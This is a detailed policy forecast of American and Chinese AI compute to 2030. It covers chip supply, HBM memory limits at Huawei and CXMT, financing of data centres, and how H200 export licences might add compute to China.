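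Designers get around some of this by making each chip more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's unit sales rise only from 4.5 million in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026, so most of its growth in compute comes from better chips. TSMC plans to package about two and a half times as much silicon into one chip in 2028 as in 2026, which would let this growth continue for a while. But larger chips use more silicon and memory, so they don't remove the limits on either.

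Further back in the supply chain, Europe 2031 assumes there will be about 700 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, by 2031. In theory, they could make enough chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards, or about half that if they spend half their time on phones, laptops and other products. It forecasts 370 GW worldwide by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, with yearly growth falling from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold. Growth in H100e would be higher because new chips do more per watt. OpenAI's compute grew about a third faster than its power in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate of improvement, 1.25-fold growth in power would mean roughly 1.7-fold growth in compute.

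Of the possible limits on growth, people disagree most about money. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending was growing 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew 23%, so spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On these trends, Oracle's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was already negative and Amazon's was just turning negative. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027 and Meta's later that year. The Next Web reported that Amazon's free cash flow over the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026 had fallen to $1.2 billion, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

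A company with negative free cash flow can keep building if investors will cover the difference. The Decoder reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that all five companies remained profitable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged. It concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom and two investment firms plan to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

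The details of the Anthropic deal are less reassuring. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips, and Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of it. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the unprotected part, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected part. Google backs much of the data-centre debt in a similar way. Both guarantors profit from the buildout, so a downturn that left Anthropic unable to pay would probably hurt them too. The Information reports the view, contrary to Epoch's, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, 20 GW would cost $1 trillion. Investors have been willing to lend so far, but the amounts needed after 2027 are far larger than those in these deals.

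### Three paths to 2030

The paths below start from an American stock of 40 million H100e in December 2026 and a flow of 25 million during 2026. Each multiplier is the factor by which the stock grows in a given year.

| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Stock in December 2030, millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1,560 |
| Slowing | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 340 |
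| Stalled | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 140 |

The fast path continues the trend since 2024, which is plausible for a year or two but very demanding after that. With chips improving 30% a year, spending would have to grow 1.9-fold annually and would exceed $10 trillion in 2030, about a third of current US GDP. The world would also need roughly 550 to 750 GW of AI capacity, well over half of what all the EUV machines could theoretically support. Epoch AI argues that once the leading laboratories depend on total supply, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The same reasoning applies here, though less strongly, so the fast path is best treated as an upper bound unless economic growth speeds up in that way.

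The slowing path combines Vanguard's spending forecast with the usual 30% improvement in chips. The American flow rises from 25 million H100e in 2026 to 46 million in 2027 and about 110 million in 2030. This is the best central case, because it follows from what investors now expect companies to spend and its growth slows in a similar way to the growth Europe 2031 derives from chip supply. Its weakest assumption is that the improvement stays at 30%. If chips improve faster, as they may have in 2025, the stock will be larger.

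In the stalled path, companies keep adding 25 million H100e a year. That could happen if lenders pulled back and spending fell by almost a quarter each year, but chips became cheap enough to offset the drop. Even then, the stock more than triples by 2030. Retirement starts to matter in this case. If chips last five years, the 15 million H100e from before 2026 will be gone, leaving a total of 125 million instead of 140 million.

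The fast and slowing paths differ by only 16% at the end of 2027 but by a factor of more than four at the end of 2030. Which path is right therefore matters little for forecasts of an infusion's effect within a year or so, but a lot for claims about 2030.

### Deliberate pacing

American developers might also choose to slow down. In October 2026, Parrack's paper for Forethought examined whether the United States was in a position to slow frontier development. In November, the AI Futures Project published a plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move some compute from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay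 by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

The plan does not require companies to buy fewer chips, so it does not directly change the stock. Pacing might reduce demand for chips if slower progress disappointed customers, or increase it if companies had more compute to sell.

Pacing would still change the race a great deal. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. If developers in both countries started at that share and only American developers adopted the 15% cap, the American advantage in research compute would fall from about 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, while the ratio of the two countries' total compute would stay the same. An analyst who wants to include pacing should therefore keep one of the three growth paths and lower the share of American compute that goes to research.

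## Projecting the trailing state's growth: Huawei and other supply

China has about 4.4 million H100e in December 2026, roughly a ninth of the American stock. Its growth over the next few years will come mostly from its own chip industry, since Nvidia has stopped its legal sales there and better enforcement could cut smuggling. Huawei-designed chips provide most of the computing power that Chinese factories produce, and memory is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Forecasts of Chinese compute differ largely because analysts disagree about how much memory Huawei can get.

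### From memory wafers to computing power

An AI chip combines one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make HBM, manufacturers print memory dies on silicon wafers, cut them out and stack them eight or more high. A defect at any stage can ruin the stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are trying to make HBM at scale. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips.

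When memory is the limit, Huawei's yearly output is

H100e = wafers × usable gigabytes per wafer ÷ gigabytes per chip × H100e per chip

Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei's plans starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Because these are year-end rates, CXMT's total for 2026 is far below twelve times 30,000. A wafer also takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these two adjustments cut Huawei's 2026 output to a quarter of what the year-end rate would give, the equivalent of about 90,000 CXMT wafers instead of 360,000.

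Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT's. That gives Huawei about 76,500 wafers. The model turns them into 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes (GB) each, so a wafer must provide about 300 GB of usable memory, or a dozen finished stacks. The chip in question, the Ascend 950DT, is half as fast as an H100:

76,500 × 300 ÷ 96 × 0.5 ≈ 120,000 H100e

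Usable memory per wafer depends heavily on yield, the share of output that works. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, the same number of wafers would support about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips.

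### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei's actual output is much higher than 120,000 H100e because most of its chips don't use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates the year's output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, with a combined computing power of 880,000 H100e. The table splits this by memory source, using Epoch's chip counts. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as 0.5 H100e and each older 910C as 0.8.

| Memory source | Chip | Chips | H100e |
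|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nearly two fifths of the computing power depends on old stocks of foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out this year. Another two fifths comes from the 950PR, a chip that Huawei designed to cope with the memory shortage. It moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the rate of the 950DT or the H100. The chip suits the stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt, because that stage needs more arithmetic for each piece of data than writing the answer does. Counting the 950PR in H100e therefore overstates its value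 for most other work.

Huawei is making nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, but the total computing power of those chips is growing more slowly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts its 2025 output at 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and most of the rest weaker 910Bs. That is about 570,000 H100e, so output in 2026 is up only about 1.5-fold. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow at a similar rate, from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, or 1.6-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

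In Epoch's central estimate, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges it is no more than 6%. The least certain part of the estimate is the smuggled memory, which Epoch inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls speculative. But memory smuggled in 2026 accounts for only about 5% of the year's output, so even a large error would change the total little.

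### Two years on Chinese memory alone

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's growth depends mainly on how fast China can make HBM. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM as its only memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028. On that assumption, Nvidia's advantage would fall from roughly 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. The actual 2026 gap is about 25-fold, because Huawei also has the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR.

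| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute (the product of the two rows above) | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT starts from almost nothing. A million H100e in 2028 means about a million Ascend 960 chips with 288 GB each, or more than twelve times as much memory as in 2026. If CXMT expands steadily within each year, Huawei gets about seven times as many wafers, and the rest of the increase has to come from better yields. Nvidia's memory supply also grows, but from a much larger base, and Epoch assumes Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls from 52% to 44%.

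Over the same period, Nvidia's chips will provide far more compute per gigabyte of memory than Huawei's. Epoch expects Nvidia's 2028 chip, Rubin Ultra, to perform 38 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic with about 256 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 was planned to perform about 4 petaflops with 288 GB. Rubin Ultra would therefore have nearly eleven times as much compute per gigabyte, and the ratio across all the chips the two companies make is about nine. This part of the forecast depends on a product that Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Early reports put Rubin Ultra's memory at a terabyte, which would mean a quarter as much compute per gigabyte as with 256 GB, while more recent reports go as low as 192 GB.

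Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic performance, and bandwidth is often the better guide for inference. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. That is still very small, but it is three times Huawei's share measured by arithmetic performance.

### Is the memory arriving?

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the ramp in Chinese HBM production may be running behind. Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E only around the end of the year, and that in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a maker it hadn't named. That memory may come from abroad, and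 if none of it is Chinese, Epoch's figure of 120,000 H100e from CXMT and XMC may be too high.

An error of that size hardly matters for 2026, but a delay would matter a lot for 2028. If CXMT's whole ramp came a year late, only about half as many wafers would be ready for 2028's chips, and their yields would probably be lower too.

CXMT can afford to expand. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, puts its third-quarter revenue at 118.7 billion yuan, more than seven times as much as a year earlier, because of new capacity and high prices for ordinary memory. But those prices also make HBM a costly choice, because each wafer CXMT moves to HBM, where most of the output currently fails, could have been sold as ordinary memory. Beijing may well push CXMT to switch wafers to HBM anyway.

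Smuggled HBM could fill part of the gap. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Reuters' sources said HBM already costs several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

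### Processors and SMIC's limits

Chinese factories can make far more processor dies than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could have supplied 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, far more than Huawei finished. They calculated that with unlimited HBM, China could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100e, over four times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's actual production but only 17% of Nvidia's output.

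Processor capacity should keep growing. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced production lines will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and Huawei is building its own factories. Tom's Hardware describes a more ambitious plan to reach 100,000 wafers a month within two years and 500,000 by 2030. But new capacity takes time to produce finished chips, because an Ascend processor spends about eight months in production, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC.

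SMIC's larger problem is how much computing power it can fit on each piece of silicon. US and allied export controls keep it from buying EUV lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more, and TSMC will have moved to a newer process by then.

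Huawei can make up for this with larger dies or more dies per chip, but large dies fail more often. In Epoch AI's illustration, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. If defects are spread evenly, a die with area A has a yield of 0.7 raised to the power A/137. The yield would be 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, like the two in the 910C, and 35% for one of 400 square millimetres, like those in the 950. The low yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip has less computing power than its 2025 chip. SMIC's real yields are uncertain, but in 2025 Epoch cited reports that they were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

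These limits will matter more as memory becomes less scarce. Huawei has to put more processor silicon in each chip to get more compute from each gigabyte of memory, so SMIC's output could at some point become the bottleneck again.

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026, and the first Ascend with stacked layers is due in 2030. Huawei aims for the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, several generations beyond what SMIC can print in a single layer. Most of the bonding equipment is outside US export controls, and Chinese companies are experienced in chip packaging. But yield is a problem for large dies. At the defect rate in Epoch's illustration, about half of two-layer stacks made from phone dies would work, compared with only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre AI dies, even before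 any bonding failures. Nvidia also plans to stack processor layers in 2028, using much denser silicon. Stacking could speed up Huawei's growth in the 2030s, but it is unlikely to add much compute before the end of 2030.

### The accelerated roadmap

Huawei announced earlier launch dates for its next chips on 17 September 2026, after Epoch had done its detailed modelling. The Ascend 960 was originally due in the fourth quarter of 2027. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the 960DT will now launch in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third. 董's Chinese report on the same event, *华为全联接大会*, adds that the Ascend 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029, each doubling computing power again.

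Launching the Ascend 960DT earlier would add little computing power while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, reported that a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s would perform 8 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, which makes each chip equal to about one H100. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is enough memory for three 96-GB 950DTs, which together provide 1.5 H100e. A quick switch to the 960DT would therefore reduce Huawei's H100e total by up to a third for a given supply of HBM, though developers would get a chip better suited to large models. Switching from the 144-GB version of the 950DT would leave the total unchanged, because that version has the same compute per gigabyte as the 960DT.

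Other changes help Huawei more. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that the 960PR's speed on 4-bit numbers would be twice what people expected. H100e totals based on 8-bit arithmetic don't count this improvement, so they will increasingly understate the performance of Huawei's chips on work that can use 4-bit numbers. A week after the announcement, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, noted that Huawei was now aiming for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, but they still expected it to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output.

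Launch dates are also a poor guide to volume. Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR in January 2026 but planned full-scale shipments only for the second half of the year. According to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei admitted at the September event that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

### Why other forecasts differ

Some analysts project chip counts directly instead of starting from memory. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) projects that Huawei will make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Its aggressive case doubles each number. Even in that case, Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's falls from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the lower case, it falls to 1% in 2027.

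The aggressive case was more accurate for 2025. Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips that year, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in 腾讯科技's Chinese news report *华为“韬定律”新进展*. McGuire's 4% figure for 2026 is also close to Epoch's estimate, although it requires 2 million chips and Epoch's requires only 1.5 million.

The two forecasts diverge in 2027, partly because they make different assumptions about Nvidia. McGuire assumes Nvidia's chip sales will grow 50% a year, while Epoch expects 31% growth in 2026. McGuire's 4 million Ascend 950s would provide about 2 million H100e. For that to be only 2% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would have to make around 100 million H100e in 2027, a level Epoch expects it to approach in 2028. The 4 million chips would also need at least 380 million GB of memory. That is more HBM than Epoch expects Huawei to get from Chinese factories even in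 2028, so most of the chips would have to use slower or smuggled memory.

Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about memory. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that without smuggling Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. That range is close to Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The totals differ mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei put it in half of its chips.

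Forecasts that cover every source of Chinese compute depend most on trade policy. One from early 2026 projected that China would acquire about 800,000 H100e that year (the equivalent of 320,000 B300s), with a 90% range of 375,000 to 1.5 million H100e. Legally imported H200s made up about 60% of that total and Chinese-made Ascends only a quarter. The H200s ended up in storage, while Huawei's output seems to have been more than four times what the forecast implied, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the total.

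### Cambricon, Alibaba and smuggled chips

According to IDC, Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, so Huawei's Chinese rivals together shipped about as many as Huawei. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, sold 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon sold about 116,000 each. Many of the rivals' chips are much weaker than Huawei's, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese-made computing power.

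郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍*, reported that Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 9.5 billion yuan, up 107% from a year earlier. The company aims for total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan from 2026 to 2028. If its 2026 revenue is about 13.5 billion, revenue would have to keep doubling in both 2027 and 2028 to reach that total.

Revenue is currently a poor guide to compute, though, because Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised prices by 20 to 50% to cover the cost of memory. Cambricon has run into the same shortage as Huawei. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

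A forecast shouldn't just add up each company's growth plans, because a stack of HBM that goes to Cambricon can't also go to Huawei. Epoch's model therefore lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If XMC's HBM is also counted, other designers would have nearly half as much Chinese HBM as Huawei in 2028.

Adding Huawei's 880,000 H100e, about 220,000 from other Chinese designers and the 620,000 implied by this year's suspicious server trade puts China's 2026 supply at roughly 1.7 million. That is less than the 2.4 million included in the starting stock of 4.4 million, but within the range of 1.6 to 3.2 million implied by American and Chinese shares of world supply. Trade records probably miss some smuggling, so 4.4 million is still a reasonable starting point. If 1.7 million is right, China has about 3.7 million H100e and the compute ratio is already close to 11.

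### How far production could grow by 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030 and to devote more than 30% of it to HBM, up from 9% in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that CXMT's HBM capacity could grow about tenfold from the end of 2026. Its more optimistic case has all Chinese memory makers together starting 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast, and using 30% of them for HBM. HBM capacity would then grow 18-fold, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

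More memory accounts for only part of this jump. Epoch assumes that Huawei's 2030 chip will have four times the computing power of the Ascend 960 but only a third more memory, so each gigabyte supports three times as much compute. Huawei hasn't published specifications for that chip. If compute per gigabyte didn't improve, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100e.

If Nvidia's yearly output is 100 times Huawei's in 2028, and that ratio keeps halving every two years as it does between 2026 and 2028 in the forecast based on Chinese HBM, Huawei would match Nvidia's output around 2041. Closing a 100-fold gap takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, halvings, which is about 13 years at two years each.

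The date of equality depends much more on the halving time than on the starting ratio. If the advantage halved every year, equality would come in 2034 or 2035. If it halved every two years but started at 25-fold, Huawei's gap in 2026, equality would still take more than nine years. Faster expansion at CXMT, more compute per gigabyte, looser controls on memory or lithography, or a slowdown in American buying would all shorten the halving time.

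Some of these improvements can't continue for long. Raising the share of memory wafers used for HBM from 9% to 30% more than triples HBM supply, but China couldn't triple the share again without making almost no memory for phones and computers. The rapid gains of the late 2020s could therefore slow. Extending the trend to 2041 shows only how long the process would take at a given rate.

Huawei's total sales of computing power would also take longer to catch up with Nvidia's than its yearly output would. Suppose Nvidia's output grows 1.5-fold a year and Huawei's grows about 2.1-fold, fast enough to halve the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's every two years. When their yearly outputs become equal, Nvidia will still have sold about 1.6 times as much computing power in total, because more of its sales date from earlier years. Huawei would need a little over a year more to match Nvidia's total.

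### Three paths for China

The paths below project the flow of chips to all of China, starting from 4.4 million H100e in December 2026. They include every source except legal Nvidia sales, which count as a possible infusion, and chips rented abroad. Other Chinese designers add half as much computing power as Huawei. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| Path | Flow in 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Stock in December 2030 |
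|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 13 |
| Central | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 24 |
| Optimistic | 1.9 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 24 | 42 |

In the lowest path, smuggling stops, Chinese designers use only Chinese HBM, and Huawei makes 1 million H100e in 2028 and about 3 million in 2030. The 2030 figure assumes that HBM capacity grows tenfold and that compute per gigabyte does not improve after the Ascend 960.

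The central path adds about 400,000 H100e a year in 2027 and 2028 from Huawei chips with slower memory. It also includes smuggled chips, assuming that spending on them stays at the 2026 level and each dollar buys 30% more compute each year. In 2030, Huawei makes 5 million H100e, between the 3 million of the lowest path and the 8 million that tenfold HBM growth would allow if Huawei's chips improved as much as Epoch assumes. The optimistic path differs only after 2028, when Huawei's output rises to 15 million H100e in 2030, the middle of Epoch's range.

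China's flow stays near 2 million H100e in 2027 even on the central path, because growth in Chinese HBM mostly replaces the exhausted stockpile. If the American stock follows its slowing path, the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises from about 9 now to 16 at the end of 2028, then falls to 14 by the end of 2030. The ratio ends at about 8, slightly below today's level, on the optimistic path and reaches 26 on the lowest path.

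American growth affects the outcome about as much as Chinese production does. If American companies stop increasing their purchases and their stock reaches only 140 million H100e in 2030, the ratio falls to about 6 on China's central path and just over 3 on its optimistic one. Retiring old chips would change these results only slightly, since scrapping every Chinese chip from before 2026 would lower China's stock on the central path by 8%. The Chinese figures for 2029 and 2030 are much less certain than those for the next two years, because they depend on memory factories that aren't yet running and chips that Huawei hasn't fully described.

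## Specifying the infusion: size, timing and whether it repeats

China's growth paths to 2030 leave out legal purchases of Nvidia's data-centre chips, so an analyst can add a sale of any size on top of them. The computing power a sale adds depends on the chip model as well as the number of chips. Two million H20s provide 300,000 H100e, two million H200s provide 2 million, and two million B300s provide 5 million. The effect also depends on when the chips start running, how many of them replace chips China would have obtained anyway, and whether Nvidia makes the same sale again the next year.

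### From a sale to working compute

At any given date,

net infusion = (chips running − chips they replaced) × H100e per chip

Suppose Chinese companies buy 200,000 H200s and have 150,000 of them running by December, but would otherwise have smuggled in 75,000 similar chips. The net infusion in December is 75,000 H100e, well under half of the 200,000 chips sold. Phillips-Robins expects a small sale to replace computing power that China would have obtained in other ways. This replacement should matter less for a sale of several million chips, because smugglers and foreign data centres can supply only a limited amount.

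An H200 counts as one H100e, but that may understate its advantage over Chinese chips. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 80% by its specifications. If the 60% figure is right, a million H200s would match about 1.7 million 910Cs instead of 1.25 million.

The delivery schedule matters because few buyers receive all their chips at once. If a million chips arrive evenly over a year and each takes six months to start running, only 500,000 are running at the end of the year. The legal route for H200s is also slow. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test them before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules. The chips therefore cross the Pacific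 twice, and the importer pays a 25% duty when they enter the United States.

Once the chips arrive, they need buildings and electricity. Each H200 uses 700 watts, and cooling and other overheads add as much again, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need about 840 megawatts, five times as much as Huawei's Horinger site had in August 2026. Horinger took 14 months to add 62,000 H100e, so a large shipment would have to go to many sites at once. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred thousand chips would take three months to go from delivery to operation, and several million would take six to twelve months.

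Companies could save time by removing weaker chips to free up power. China's 1.5 million H20s draw about 600 megawatts, enough to run 860,000 H200s. The swap would remove about 225,000 H100e of H20s, for a net gain of roughly 630,000 H100e. Developers might hesitate, though, because H20s are good for serving users.

There is little evidence on how quickly AI chips wear out. If 10% fail or go out of use each year, about two thirds of an infusion is still running after four years, compared with about two fifths at 20%. Chinese companies have good reason to keep old chips because they have so few. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 controls. The growth paths for both countries leave out retirement, so the simplest approach is to leave it out for the infusion too and then check whether a rate of 10% or 20% changes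 the answer.

A sale that repeats every year is a flow, and it can change the compute ratio for as long as it lasts. Published scenarios aren't always clear about whether the sale repeats. McGuire's scenario adds 4.5 million chips in 2027 to an initial three million H200s, though the initial three million are often treated as a single delivery. The total of 7.5 million H100e is 1.7 times China's stock in December 2026.

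### Three earlier supplies

China has received large amounts of foreign hardware before. The table lists three of these supplies in H100e, with each H20 counted as 0.15 and each 910C as 0.8.

| Supply | Size | Most compute it could provide, H100e | When it ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia sales in 2024, mostly H20s | About 1 million chips | 150,000 | H20 sales stopped in April 2025, but the chips still work |
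| Ascend processor dies from TSMC, 2023 and 2024 | Nearly 3 million dies | 1.2 million | Probably around the end of 2026, or later if SMIC supplied many dies |
| HBM stored before the December 2024 controls | About 13 million stacks | 1.3 million | During 2026, on Epoch AI's estimate |

Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. It later relented, but Beijing then blocked imports. The chips sold in 2024 fell from about 7.5% of China's stock at the end of 2025 to 3.4% now, although probably few of them have stopped working.

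Huawei obtained the TSMC dies through a shell company, in violation of US export controls. Each 910C needs two dies, so the stockpile of three million would be enough for 1.5 million chips. The 910Cs and 910Bs that Huawei made in 2025 contained about 1.5 million dies, and this year's 910Cs contain another 860,000. If TSMC made all of these dies, the stockpile would be nearly gone after counting the chips from 2024 too. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of them. If SMIC made a large share, Huawei still has TSMC dies left.

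A 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. The dies and the memory go into the same chips, so together they could provide at most about 1.2 million H100e, limited by the scarcer part. Adding the two to get 2.5 million H100e would count the same chips twice.

Stockpiled parts also add compute much more gradually than finished chips do. Huawei turned its dies and memory into roughly 900,000 H100e over 2025 and 2026, so an analyst should spread that compute over those two years. Production falls when a stockpile of parts runs out, whereas finished chips already delivered keep running after the supply ends.

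### What Washington and Beijing allowed

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case licensing for the H200 and for equivalent or weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, or perhaps 2 million. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that.

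The rule set a maximum and left the actual volume to individual licences. Phillips-Robins explains that the Commerce Department can specify how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and can revoke it at any time. The State, Energy and Defense departments also take part in licensing decisions. He cites chip sales to the Persian Gulf as a precedent. President Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of Nvidia chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000 chips.

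Something similar happened with the H200, but this time the main obstacle was the Chinese government. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, which held the orders back. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He was describing new sales, not the Nvidia chips already in China.

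*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing relaxed its position slightly in August. According to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each company to buy. Regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest of their purchases outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong, but according to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong doesn't have the power to run the chips.

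Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. The article also cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, mainly for training, because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

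| Measure of H200 supply to China in 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|
| Most that the January rule might allow | 2 million |
| US clearances, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 | 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 |
| Imports that Beijing might approve | Under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales from late July to late October, at $25,000 a chip | 96,000 |
| Reported deliveries to large mainland companies | Perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 |

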